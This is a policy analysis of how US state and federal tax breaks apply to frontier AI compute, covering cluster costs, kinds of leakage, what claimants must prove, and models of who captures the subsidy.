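# Tax credits and subsidies for frontier AI compute: design, leakage and verification

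## Subsidized computing and the ways a benefit can miss its purpose

Frontier AI compute means the computing work of training and running the most capable AI models, and the specialized chips, networking, buildings and power that companies use to do it. Governments subsidize it mostly by collecting less tax on it than they otherwise would. Economists call the forgone revenue a tax expenditure because it reduces public funds as much as direct spending would. The best-documented benefits in the United States are state tax breaks for data centers in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about frontier AI. A CNBC count found full or partial sales tax exemptions for data centers in 42 states, according to Public Sector Consultants' *Economic Impacts and Policy Considerations for Data Center Development in Michigan* (2026), a study for the Michigan Chamber Foundation.

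Some of this money buys computing capacity that would otherwise not exist or would be located elsewhere. The rest is leakage, the part of a benefit that does not buy the additional activity it was meant to support.

### What a cluster contains and what it costs

According to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a data center usually contains racks of servers with general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), fiber-optic cables and switches to connect them, batteries and generators for power cuts, and cooling equipment that runs constantly. The racks in an AI data center hold mostly accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. One common rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the draw of an ordinary data center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about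 AI data centers*. Air removes that much heat poorly, so operators run liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. Power comes from the grid, plants built for the site, or both.

Racks account for most of the cost of a cluster. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the price of one NVL72 rack at about $3 million and the full cost of putting it into service at $4.5 million. At that full cost, a $10 billion cluster would hold about 2,200 racks and 160,000 GPUs. It would have roughly a quarter of a gigawatt of capacity, based on the estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The table breaks down the cost of this cluster using the cost shares from Carpinelli and colleagues.

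| Component | Share of cost | In a $10 billion cluster | Typical life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server racks, including accelerators | 67% | $6.7 billion | 3 to 6 years |
| Electrical systems | 12% | $1.2 billion | 15 years or more |
| Cooling | 8% | $0.8 billion | 15 years or more |
| Building | 5% | $0.5 billion | 15 years or more |
| Land | 3% | $0.3 billion | does not wear out |
| Other | 5% | $0.5 billion | varies |

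Other estimates of the hardware share run from just under 60 percent to 80 percent. The low figure is based on estimates by the brokerage Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), of $3.4 million for computing hardware out of a total of $5.9 million per rack. Bernstein counts generators and turbines, while Carpinelli and colleagues assume that the owner buys its power from someone else. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of what makes a location attractive for AI data centers, cites the 80 percent figure from Bank of America. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts hardware at $30 billion of every $44 billion in cost, or about 68 percent. On all of these estimates, a tax break on equipment covers far more of the cost than one on land and buildings.

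The replacement cycle also matters, because a tax break on equipment purchases applies again to each new generation of chips. Walczak's Tax Foundation paper, *State Taxation of Data Centers*, gives a cycle of five to six years for traditional cloud computing and often three for AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume four. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost over roughly five or six years in their accounts, but a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks the real economic life is much shorter. Chips can last longer than any of these figures. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, in neither case because the chips had stopped working. Those dates are when the last machines left service, though, and an owner may have bought their successors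 years earlier.

If the owner of the example cluster replaces all its racks every six years at an unchanged price, it buys two sets in twelve years, for $13.4 billion. On a three-year cycle, it buys four sets, for $26.8 billion. A legislature that exempts "the data center" from sales tax without an end date has therefore committed itself to giving up an amount of revenue that depends on how fast chips improve.

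### Who may claim and who may gain

Four parties have a stake in a benefit for such a cluster: the company that sells the chips, the owner of the data center, the cloud company or other tenant that owns the racks, and the developer whose models run on them. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, distinguish the building from the hardware. In colocation, one company provides the space, power and cooling, and others install their own equipment, which they can use themselves or rent out over the internet as cloud computing. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own no large data centers and buy their computing from cloud companies.

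A planned data center in Saline Township, Michigan, involves several of these parties. Public Sector Consultants lists Related Digital as the developer and also names OpenAI and Oracle, a cloud company. Google, by contrast, combines several roles in one company. It designs its own accelerators with Broadcom, owns data centers, rents out computing and trains the Gemini models.

These arrangements determine who can file a claim. Sales tax falls on whoever buys the racks, property tax on whoever owns the building or the equipment, and income tax on whoever earns the profit. Michigan has one sales tax exemption for facilities whose operator gets at least 75 percent of its revenue from unaffiliated colocated businesses. It has another for "enterprise" data centers, with investment and job requirements. So the same racks can fall under different rules if a company moves them from a rented hall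 to its own.

The company that claims a tax credit may not be the one that benefits from it. A developer that rents all its computing can gain without filing a claim if the cloud company passes on its tax saving through lower hourly prices. A chip seller can also gain if the credit lets it charge more. Economists call the way these gains and losses are distributed the incidence of the credit.

### How the tax instruments work

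A tax's base is what the government charges the tax on, such as purchases for a sales tax, assessed value for a property tax, or profit for a corporate income tax. An exemption removes something from the base. If a state exempts data center equipment from sales tax, the buyer of the example cluster pays no sales tax on the $6.7 billion of racks, whether or not it makes a profit that year. Such exemptions are so widespread in the United States that Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero in its model of a typical facility.

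With a deduction, the owner of the racks subtracts their cost from its income before computing the tax, so each dollar deducted saves only the tax on that dollar. Owners normally deduct the cost of equipment that lasts several years gradually, through depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) illustrates the method with company accounts, where a $40,000 chip with a four-year life becomes an expense of $10,000 a year. Tax schedules also spread the cost over time but set their own lives and rates. If the $6.7 billion cost of the racks were deducted equally over five years, the owner would deduct $1.34 billion a year.

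Expensing lets the owner deduct the whole $6.7 billion in the first year. The total deduction stays the same, but the owner benefits from taking it earlier because money kept now is worth more than money kept later. US federal law now permanently allows expensing for machinery and equipment.

A tax credit is subtracted from the tax an owner owes. Suppose a credit for a percentage of the price of the racks comes to $300 million, and the owner owes $100 million in tax. An ordinary credit eliminates the tax, but the owner can't use the remaining $200 million that year, though many laws let a company carry it forward. If the credit is refundable, the government pays the owner the $200 million in cash. The difference is greatest for a young company with large purchases and no taxable profit.

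Whether all of this counts as subsidy is disputed. Walczak argues that a sales tax should fall only on final consumers and never on business equipment in any industry, because taxing inputs puts local firms at a disadvantage and raises prices at each stage of production. On that view, an exemption for all business machinery merely corrects the tax. He objects to exemptions that a state grants only to data centers in return for promised jobs or investment. Forgone revenue looks the same in both cases, and how much of it counts as a tax expenditure depends on what one takes the normal tax to be.

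### Five leaks

The most basic leak is a subsidy for investment that would have happened anyway, as when a state exempts the example cluster after the company has already chosen the site for its power supply. There is reason to expect this with frontier AI compute. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate, with a considerable margin for error, that a fully used AI data center earned back its cost in about a year at the on-demand rental prices of October 2025. An investment that profitable seldom needs help. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100-megawatt US facility and find that a year's delay costs its owner more than losing typical state tax incentives, so a site with quick access to power can win without a tax break. They advise governments to pause before subsidizing projects that are already well financed. Money has become tighter since the boom began. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected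 that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow by the third quarter. A company that has to borrow may respond more to a tax break than one with cash to spare.

The answer also depends on whether one counts investment in a state or in the whole country. Walczak argues that the data centers will be built anyway and that only their location is undecided. If so, a state that attracts a cluster with a tax break gains investment, but for the country the lost tax revenue only changes where the cluster is built.

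Suppliers can take a benefit by raising prices. A chip seller that knows its customers will save 6 percent in tax can charge 3 percent more and keep half the saving. This is one form of capture, which occurs when suppliers, landlords or other parties take the benefit, or when recipients shape the rules in their own favor. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of the hardware industry as oligopolies with high margins, and by Bernstein's figures Nvidia's gross profit amounts to roughly 29 percent of spending on an AI data center. A high margin shows that a seller has market power, but not how it would respond to a subsidy, which depends on how quickly supply can grow. Landlords are in a similar position wherever sites with electricity are scarce.

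Relabeling means describing ordinary spending as the kind that qualifies. For example, a company might buy servers for web hosting and report them as AI equipment. Pilz and Heim observe that AI clusters are hard to tell from general-purpose ones without knowing which hardware is inside, since both use similar buildings and servers. Transformers, cooling pipes and fiber are even harder to classify, because the same items serve both kinds of work.

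Diversion begins after an honest purchase, as when a company buys accelerators tax-free for a data center in one state and ships them to another a year later, or a developer gets support for research computing and then rents the machines to a trading firm. Outsiders often cannot be certain who is using the computing inside a finished data center, as Epoch AI acknowledges about the sites it tracks by satellite. Use can also change without bad faith. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a new generation of chips is first used to train models and later moves to inference, the work of answering users. If so, a benefit meant only for training would end up supporting inference in the normal course of business.

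Stacking means claiming several benefits on one purchase. The same rack can be exempt from state sales tax, receive a local property tax abatement and qualify for a first-year federal deduction. This is often legal. In Michigan, for instance, a facility with property tax abatements can qualify for the enterprise exemption if the local governments approve the abatements by resolution. Leakage arises when the first benefit would have been enough to attract the investment and other governments subsidize it as well.

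### The cost of an additional dollar

A simple rule turns the first of these leaks into a price. Let f be the but-for share, the fraction of subsidized investment that would not have happened in that place without the benefit. If the government gives up s for each dollar of subsidized investment I, it spends sI in total and gets fI of additional investment. The cost per additional dollar is

sI / fI = s / f.

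A state that gives up 6 cents per dollar invested in ten clusters of $10 billion each forgoes $6 billion. If three of those clusters would otherwise have gone elsewhere, f is 30 percent, and the state gains $30 billion of investment, giving up 20 cents for each dollar it attracts. If f were 10 percent, the state would give up 60 cents per dollar attracted, and at 6 percent it would give up a full dollar. Researchers have to estimate f, because nobody can observe what a company would have invested without the benefit.

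Other leaks also raise the cost, s/f. If companies in the example relabel a further $20 billion of ordinary spending, the subsidized total rises to $120 billion while additional investment stays at $30 billion. The but-for share, f, falls to 25 percent, and the cost per dollar of additional investment rises to 24 cents. Stacking a second benefit raises s instead. If that benefit is worth 4 cents and changes nobody's decision, the cost in the original example rises to 33 cents. The formula doesn't capture price rises, because a more expensive rack counts as more investment even though it does no more computing. Where suppliers take part of the benefit through higher prices, s/f understates what the public pays for computing capacity.

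The formula also leaves out any revenue that an additional cluster brings in. Saline Township projects that the project there would pay it $1.6 million in property taxes, even after a partial abatement. The township levied less than $600,000 in total in 2024. Such revenue should be subtracted from the cost of the subsidy, but only for clusters that would not have come without it.

An auditor cannot detect any of the five leaks from an invoice alone. An invoice for the racks lists the seller, the buyer, the model, the price and usually a delivery address. An auditor can use it to confirm that a purchase took place and sometimes to catch a crude false description. The alternatives the buyer considered are recorded in its internal planning files, if anywhere. Even the seller may not know what the price would have been without the subsidy. Operating logs and shipping records show later use and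 location, and another tax office's files show any second benefit on the same racks.

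## What tax laws ask a claimant to prove

Most US tax laws that lower the cost of AI hardware require a claimant to prove little more than that it spent a certain amount on a certain kind of equipment, which an invoice can show. State laws often also require a certain number of jobs. A claimant rarely has to show that the tax break changed its decision, and the main state exemptions treat a server that trains an AI model the same as one that hosts a shop's website. Legislatures wrote most of these rules for factories, laboratories or ordinary data centers.

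### State sales tax exemptions

A company owes sales tax when it buys equipment. The seller normally collects the tax, so a buyer with an exemption gives the seller a certificate and pays the price without tax. The buyer must prove its eligibility mainly before the purchase, when it applies to the state.

*Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak, 2026), a National Taxpayers Union paper, compares the rules in every state as of June 2026. According to its table, 33 states with a sales tax fully exempt new equipment for at least some data centers, and 30 of those always attach conditions. Only New York and West Virginia exempt all data centers without requiring any commitments from the buyer. Michigan does so only for multi-tenant facilities. Ten states charge the full rate, including Arizona and Ohio, which have paused exemptions for new projects.

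Virginia's version became the model for many of the others. A company signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency and commits to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs, or less in distressed areas. If it misses those thresholds, a clawback in the agreement requires it to repay the benefit. The exemption covers servers, routers, chillers, backup generators and the software that runs the equipment, and it lasts until mid-2035. Carpinelli and colleagues put the price of an NVL72 rack at about $3 million, so fifty racks would meet the investment threshold. A $10 billion cluster would cost more than sixty times the threshold, so only the jobs requirement is likely to matter for a frontier project.

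Texas has two tiers of sales tax exemption for data centers. To qualify for the state exemption, a data center needs 100,000 square feet in one building, $200 million of investment and 20 jobs that pay at least 120 percent of the county's average weekly wage. The exemption lasts ten years, or fifteen if the company invests more than $250 million in the first five. The higher tier also covers local sales tax and lasts twenty years, but it requires $500 million of investment, 250,000 square feet, 40 jobs and 20 megawatts of transmission capacity. Both tiers exclude facilities with several tenants, so a developer that puts its racks in a shared colocation hall pays tax on hardware it could buy tax-free for a building of its own. South Carolina requires the company to keep its new jobs for three consecutive years, according to Walczak's earlier Tax Foundation paper, which also found that wage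 and floor-space requirements are common.

State officials can check all of these conditions against payroll records, invoices and floor plans. None of the conditions concerns AI, so a web-hosting company and a frontier developer qualify on the same terms and neither gains by misdescribing its work. A company is more likely to mislabel equipment that falls near the edge of the exempt category. For example, it could report ordinary office computers as data center equipment. Dollar thresholds also become easier to meet when chip sellers raise their prices, which is another weakness.

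The larger gap is that a company can meet every condition with a project it had already decided to build. It can also meet the conditions once and then buy several generations of chips tax-free. Washington has dealt with the second problem by ending its exemption for replacement equipment, and Texas's time limits have a similar effect later. Minnesota collects the tax first and refunds it to qualifying buyers, so officials can examine a claim before paying the refund.

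### Property tax abatements

Most places charge property tax annually, and many states charge it on equipment as well as on land and buildings. In a colocation facility, the landlord and the tenants therefore receive separate bills. An abatement reduces one or both. Local governments normally set the terms, so it is hard to generalize about what claimants have to prove.

The underlying tax requires fairly good records of the equipment. Assessors start from the purchase price and reduce it with age, on schedules that Walczak shows vary widely. Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes computer equipment on 50 percent of its cost in the first year, then 40, 30 and 20 percent, and 10 percent every year after that. Santa Clara County, California, starts at 73 percent and falls to 2 percent by the ninth year. On Loudoun's schedule, an owner that replaces its racks every three years pays tax on an average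 of 40 percent of their cost, while one that replaces them every six years pays on about 27 percent. An abatement that covers equipment is therefore worth 50 percent more to the owner that replaces its racks every three years.

These records establish what a company owns on the assessment date. Walczak notes that companies sometimes time their replacements for just after that date. An owner could also move machines elsewhere during the year, and the assessor would not learn of it until the next assessment. The records cannot show whether the company would have chosen the site without the abatement. They also cannot show whether a landlord that receives an abatement has lowered its tenants' rent, so landlords can keep the benefit for themselves. A local abatement is also easy to stack on a state exemption for the same racks.

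### Federal expensing

The federal expensing rule, section 168(k) of the tax code, applies in the year a company puts equipment into service. The owner claims the deduction on its income tax return, using Form 4562. Interim guidance from the IRS (2026) limits the permanent 100 percent deduction to property acquired after January 19, 2025. The property must also have a recovery period of 20 years or less, under the text in the Bradford Tax Institute's *IRC Section 168k10*. The recovery period is the time over which tax law would otherwise spread the deduction. Computers have a five-year period, according to the IRS's *Figuring Depreciation Under MACRS*, so racks of computers qualify, but the shell of the building does not.

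Much of the guidance concerns dates. If a company signs a binding written contract for equipment, the tax law treats the contract date as the date of acquisition, or a later date if the company can still cancel or some condition remains open. A cloud company that signed a binding order for racks on January 10, 2025, and began using them that June could immediately deduct only 40 percent of the cost, under the older rules. If a company builds the equipment itself, the law uses the date when significant physical work begins, which the company can treat as the date its spending passes 10 percent of the total cost. The contract rule denies the larger deduction to some purchases that companies had already committed to. It works only once, because every order after the cutoff qualifies whether or not the deduction influenced it.

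The guidance sets no minimum investment, no number of jobs and no test of what the computers do. The deduction applies unless a company opts out. Web servers and AI servers receive the same treatment, so companies have no reason to pass one off as the other, although an owner does gain by classifying part of a building's cost as equipment. The main source of leakage is the deduction for purchases that companies would have made anyway. Companies can also easily combine the deduction with state benefits. By Walczak's count, eighteen states follow the federal rule in their own corporate income taxes.

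Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a law firm's review, lists proposals by Senators Wyden, Moreno, Gallego and Warner and by 30 House Democrats to deny data centers immediate deductions. Warner's proposal would exempt buildings with a sufficiently high environmental rating. Moreno's would also charge each data center a federal tax equal to its state and local incentives, which would cancel the gain from stacking. All of these plans require a legal definition of data center property, and owners would then have a reason to describe their servers as something else.

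### The research credit and rented computing

A developer that owns no hardware can still claim the research credit in section 41, because the credit is based on research spending and the company that pays for the research files the claim. Qualifying costs include wages, supplies and payments to another party for the right to use computers, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. Servers that a company buys do not count as supplies because the law excludes depreciable property.

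The rules for rented computers date from 1989. The Tax Adviser, an accounting journal, lists the three conditions in the Treasury's regulation: someone other than the claimant must own and operate the computer, the computer must be away from the claimant's premises, and the claimant must not be its primary user. A small laboratory that rents a few GPUs in a public cloud should meet these conditions easily, but a frontier developer that rents most of a data center campus for several years might fail the last one, even if it uses every machine for research.

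The outcome depends on what counts as "the computer". Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, a commentary on a separate request from OpenAI to update the rule, observes that the term could mean a GPU, a rack, a virtual machine or a whole cloud region. A developer that uses all of one GPU for a month but only 5 percent of the region containing it would be the primary user of the GPU but not of the region. The commentary also explains that the Treasury might have wanted such a rule because a computer with one main user looks more like the claimant's own equipment moved off-site than like rented access.

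Even if the rental qualifies, the computing must support qualified research. The accounting firm KPMG describes four tests, one of which requires a process of experimentation, and eight exclusions, including research after commercial production begins, research outside the United States and research that someone else funds. Under the federal regulation, published on eCFR, using computers does not in itself establish that research took place. A company could plausibly claim the credit for a training run that compares new model designs, but not for using a released model to answer customers' questions.

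One cluster can run both qualifying research and other work on the same day, and a cloud bill for GPU hours may not separate them. The claimant then has to divide the cost using its own job logs and project records. According to KPMG, the law and regulations don't prescribe a particular form for those records, which need only be usable and detailed enough to support the claim. Unless an auditor asks for the logs, the company may be the only one to check the division, so false research claims could go undetected.

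The credit, officially the "credit for increasing research activities", makes a rough allowance for spending that would have happened anyway. It applies to research spending above a base amount, which is usually based on the company's past spending. If a developer's computing bill grows quickly every year, much of the increase would have happened without the credit, so the base amount excludes less of the spending that would have happened anyway than it would for a firm with steady research costs.

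### The chip-factory credit and OpenAI's request

Section 48D, the advanced manufacturing investment credit, is far more generous. Congress created it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to attract semiconductor factories to the United States. The credit was originally 25 percent of qualifying investment, the rate that still appears in GovInfo's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*. Counsel Stack's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*, which has the newer text, gives a rate of 35 percent for property placed in service after December 31, 2025.

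The factory's owner files the claim and must show that the facility's primary purpose is to manufacture semiconductors or the machines that make them. Under the Treasury regulation, as republished on CustomsMobile, these products must make up more than half of the facility's potential output, measured by production cost, revenue or units. The property must also be integral to the factory, so offices don't count. A data center fails the primary-purpose test however many chips it contains, because it produces computing services rather than chips.

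A company must begin construction by the end of 2026. According to *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, it can show this by doing significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation, or by spending at least 5 percent of the total cost. Permits, designs and site clearing are not enough. The company must then keep the project moving.

This credit has the strictest payment rules of the five benefits. A claimant can take it in cash, but the Treasury may first require registration and supporting information to prevent fraud and duplicate claims. A company that receives too much must return the excess, plus 20 percent unless it had reasonable cause for the error. If the owner sells the property or stops using it for its qualifying purpose within five years, it must repay part of the credit. These rules help prevent relabeling and diversion, but they don't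 require a company to show that it needed the money.

The law excludes the cost of construction done before its enactment, but not projects that companies had already planned. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the credit, notes that the chipmaker TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020, two years before the law. The early announcement shows why a construction date is weak evidence that the credit caused a project, though it doesn't prove that TSMC would have built on the same scale without help.

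In a letter of October 27, 2025, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed working with Congress to extend this credit to AI data centers, AI server production, the semiconductor supply chain and grid components such as transformers (Lehane, 2025). Lehane argued that this would lower the cost of capital, reduce the risk of early investment and draw in private money. The one-paragraph proposal does not specify which data centers should qualify or what their owners would have to prove. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the request on November 7 and presented it as support for American industry in general, including makers of turbines and steel (Business Day, 2025).

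Critics objected quickly. A letter to White House officials, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, described the request as an attempt to repurpose a credit for domestic chip production to subsidize OpenAI's data centers. *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, a Bloomberg Government column, argued that Congress should tie any such support to clear and measurable public benefits.

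Congress has not granted the request. The amendment history in Counsel Stack shows one change to section 48D since 2022, the higher rate, which became law almost four months before Lehane's letter. In May 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other trade groups asked Congress to extend the credit's deadline and cover chip design and research, according to Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit Anchoring $640 Billion* (2026). By that account, their letter did not ask Congress to include data centers.

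In August, the Senate Finance Committee's leaders from both parties reaffirmed their support for extending the credit. As of November 26, it was still due to expire, according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026). Congress could extend it in a government funding bill due by December 11, or renew it retroactively after it lapses, as it often does with tax provisions. Congress looks unlikely to expand the credit to cover data centers soon, because Wyden, who will chair the committee, wants to tax them more heavily. Frontier AI compute may still benefit indirectly from the existing credit. The Cato Institute notes that TSMC's Arizona plant now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Nvidia's customers benefit, however, only if the credit increases supply or lowers prices.

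### The five tests compared

The table sets out these rules as they apply to computing equipment or, for section 48D, to the factories that make its chips.

| Benefit | Taxable event or trigger | Who files | What the claimant must show | What usually goes unchecked | Leaks it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sales tax exemption | Buying equipment | Buyer of the racks | Usually investment and jobs; sometimes wages, floor space or power | Whether the project would have come anyway; what the servers do | Investment that would have happened anyway, diversion, stacking |
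| Property tax abatement | Owning property on the assessment date | Owner of the building or racks | Value and age of the property, plus any local conditions | Whether tenants share the saving; where machines go between assessments | Investment that would have happened anyway, capture by landlords, stacking |
| Federal expensing, section 168(k) | Putting equipment into service | Owner of the equipment | Cost, acquisition date and type of property | Whether the deduction changed the purchase; what the equipment computes | Investment that would have happened anyway, stacking, relabeling of building costs |
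| Research credit, section 41 | Paying for research | Company that pays for the research | Experimentation; for rented computers, separate ownership and no primary use | How the company divides computing time, unless it faces an audit | Relabeling |
| Chip-factory credit, section 48D | Putting factory property into service | Owner of the factory | Mostly chip-related output and construction under way by the end of 2026 | Whether the owner would have built the factory anyway | Investment that would have happened anyway, capture by suppliers |

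Of these rules, only the research credit depends on how a company uses computing time, and it has no category for AI. The state conditions depend on a project's size and payroll. A legislature that wanted to subsidize frontier AI compute specifically would have to write a new test.

### Three benefits on a $10 billion purchase

The benefits differ greatly in value. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of AI chips at a price that does not depend on the tax rules. A full exemption from a 6 percent sales tax would save it $600 million at the time of purchase.

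That figure is what the state gives up. The buyer gains somewhat less, because it could have deducted the sales tax from its income as part of the equipment's cost. If the company had paid the $600 million, it would have recovered 21 percent of it, or $126 million, through lower federal income tax. The exemption therefore leaves the company $474 million better off and brings the federal government $126 million in extra tax.

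Expensing changes only the timing of the deductions, which save $2.1 billion in total at a 21 percent tax rate. With expensing, the full saving arrives in the first year. The standard five-year schedule spreads it over six tax years because it treats the equipment as entering service halfway through the first one. The next table counts the first year's saving at full value and discounts later savings at 8 percent a year.

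| Tax year | Share of cost deducted | Tax saved | Value in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $420 million | $420 million |
| 2 | 32% | $672 million | $622 million |
| 3 | 19.2% | $403 million | $346 million |
| 4 | 11.52% | $242 million | $192 million |
| 5 | 11.52% | $242 million | $178 million |
| 6 | 5.76% | $121 million | $82 million |
| Total | 100% | $2,100 million | $1,840 million |

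The gain from expensing is the difference between $2,100 million and $1,840 million, or about $260 million. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the gain falls to about $140 million, and at 12 percent it rises to about $364 million. All this assumes that the company has enough taxable profit to use the deduction at once.

A 35 percent credit would be worth $3.5 billion, nearly six times the sales tax exemption and more than thirteen times the gain from expensing. Buyers of AI chips cannot claim it now, because section 48D covers factories. If Congress extended the credit to them on its present terms, a buyer would have to subtract the $3.5 billion from the cost it deducts. That would raise its later income tax by $735 million and leave a net gain of about $2.8 billion.

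The repayment rule would work poorly for AI hardware. Under the general rules for investment credits, an owner that disposes of property during its fourth year of use repays 40 percent of the credit. A company that routinely replaces its chips after slightly more than three years would therefore owe $1.4 billion. Congress could shorten the repayment period for computing equipment, but owners could then sell subsidized chips sooner without penalty.

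An additional dollar costs s/f. With a but-for share of 30 percent, that is 20 cents for the 6 percent exemption, about 9 cents for expensing, and $1.17 for the credit before counting the later tax increase. The credit costs less than a dollar per additional dollar only if the but-for share is above 35 percent. According to Lehane's letter, planned investment at OpenAI's first six Stargate sites was more than $400 billion over three years. If all of it qualified, a 35 percent credit would cost at least $140 billion. That is about twice the cost of the existing program, which the Cato Institute puts at more than $70 billion based on official estimates.

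### Correction or subsidy

Walczak argues that sales tax should not fall on business equipment. If he is right, the $600 million in the example is a correction to the tax and not a subsidy. The Tax Foundation and the National Taxpayers Union have both published this argument, but Walczak wrote both papers, so they don't count as independent support.

Walczak's main evidence is how states treat factories. He reports that 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax exempt manufacturing machinery by right, and that only Nevada makes manufacturers promise jobs or investment in return. The definitions of exempt machinery predated large data centers and did not clearly cover equipment that produces digital services. When states began to compete for data centers in the late 2000s, they offered similar relief as an incentive with conditions. Walczak thinks this gap in the definitions made an ordinary exemption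 look like special treatment. He writes that critics in Texas attack a data center exemption worth more than $1 billion, while the manufacturing exemption, worth $11.5 billion a year, attracts no opposition.

He also argues that the tax would fall unusually heavily on a business that replaces its equipment so often. His Tax Foundation model assumes a $1 billion data center with $33 million in annual profit. At the average combined state and local rate of 7.52 percent, the data center would owe $58.3 million in its first year, nearly two years of profit, and an average of $9.7 million a year after that. The burden depends on the assumed profit. A fully used AI data center that earned back its cost in about a year, as Carpinelli and colleagues estimated for late 2025, could bear the tax much more easily.

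Critics reply that many of the services a data center sells also escape sales tax, so a state that exempts the servers may collect little at any stage. Walczak answers that businesses use most cloud services to make other products, which the state can tax when a consumer buys them. He estimates that services free to consumers make up about 15 percent of data center output, but he infers this from sources such as network traffic and concedes that it is imprecise. The share may differ for frontier AI, which makes an estimate for data centers in general a poor guide. Lehane wrote that most of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users paid nothing, though these users may account for a smaller share of its computing than of its user base.

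The comparison with factories is also questionable. In states where the machinery exemption covers only manufacturers, an insurance company with its own server room may pay sales tax on its computers. Exempting a $150 million data center then treats it like a factory, but gives it an advantage over businesses like the insurer that use the same equipment. Walczak would exempt the insurer as well.

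Walczak's principle does not support every tax break. He finds abatements of property tax on land and buildings hard to justify, because that tax applies broadly to all businesses. The Cato Institute makes a similar distinction in federal law. It regards most of the provisions Congress might deny to data centers, including expensing, as generally available rules, but considers a 35 percent credit payable in cash a subsidy by any measure.

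The two views lead to opposite conclusions about job and investment conditions. If the exemption corrects a mistake in the sales tax, the conditions have no purpose. They wrongly deny the exemption to smaller data centers and, in Texas, to shared ones, and they add compliance costs for the rest. A state that held this view would exempt the equipment by right and check only that the buyer used it in a business. It would not need to know whether the exemption had attracted the project, just as it does not need to know this when it exempts a factory's equipment.

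If the exemption is a subsidy, the conditions are what the state gets in return, and at present they require little of the company. Data centers employ few people for their cost, and a company meets the investment requirement by building what it already planned. A state that treated the exemption as a subsidy would have reason to demand evidence that the project depended on it and to make the company repay if it did not deliver. If the purpose were frontier AI compute, the state would also need to specify how much computing capacity it was paying for, who should be able to use it, and for how long.

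## Economic models of who gains from a compute subsidy

Whichever of the buyer or seller responds less to price keeps more of a tax saving, regardless of which one files the claim. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity that buyers want or sellers supply when the price changes by 1 percent.

### How buyers and sellers divide a subsidy

Suppose a government gives buyers a subsidy t on every rack. If the seller charges p, the buyer's net cost is p − t, and the market balances where supply at the first price equals demand at the second:

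S(p) = D(p − t).

Now let the subsidy rise by a small amount dt, which pushes the seller's price up by dp. Supply grows by e_s × dp, where e_s is the elasticity of supply. The buyer's net cost falls by dt − dp, so demand grows by e_d × (dt − dp), where e_d is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. The two increases must match:

e_s × dp = e_d × (dt − dp), so dp/dt = e_d / (e_s + e_d).

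That fraction is the sellers' share of the subsidy. The table applies it to the $180,000 saved by a 6 percent exemption on a $3 million rack. The table assumes that a 1 percent fall in price raises demand by 1 percent.

| Chip supply | e_s | Seller keeps | Buyer keeps | Extra racks sold | Public cost per extra dollar of racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 0.3 | $138,000 (77%) | $42,000 | 1.4% | $4.33 |
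| Intermediate | 1 | $90,000 (50%) | $90,000 | 3% | $2.00 |
| Ample | 5 | $30,000 (17%) | $150,000 | 5% | $1.20 |

When chips are scarce, the exemption mostly raises their price. The last column divides the public cost by the value of the extra racks at their original price, so the value excludes spending that only pays for higher prices.

These shares apply when the subsidy covers the whole market. If a state accounts for 5 percent of chip purchases, its exemption raises the world price in the scarce case by only about 4 percent of the subsidy, and the state's own buyers keep the other 96 percent. A state legislature therefore has less reason than Congress to worry about chip sellers capturing its money. Sellers still gain 77 cents for each dollar the state gives up, if buyers everywhere respond to price in the same way, because they collect the higher price on every chip they sell. Most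 of that gain comes from buyers elsewhere.

A state has more reason to worry about inputs that cannot be moved elsewhere. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November 2026 that land, power and buildings were critical to new data centers, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Where such sites are scarce, their owners can capture much of the tax saving by raising the rent.

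The formula also assumes that many sellers compete. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia kept 74.8 percent of its revenue as gross profit in the quarter that ended in October, which suggests that it has considerable control over its prices. For a single seller, the result depends on the shape of demand. If demand is a straight line and each chip costs the same to make, the seller raises its price by half the subsidy. If demand has the same elasticity at every price, the seller earns the most by cutting its price, and buyers gain more than the whole subsidy. Both results assume that the seller can make more chips; if it has already sold everything it can produce, it keeps the entire subsidy.

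### Chip supply in 2026

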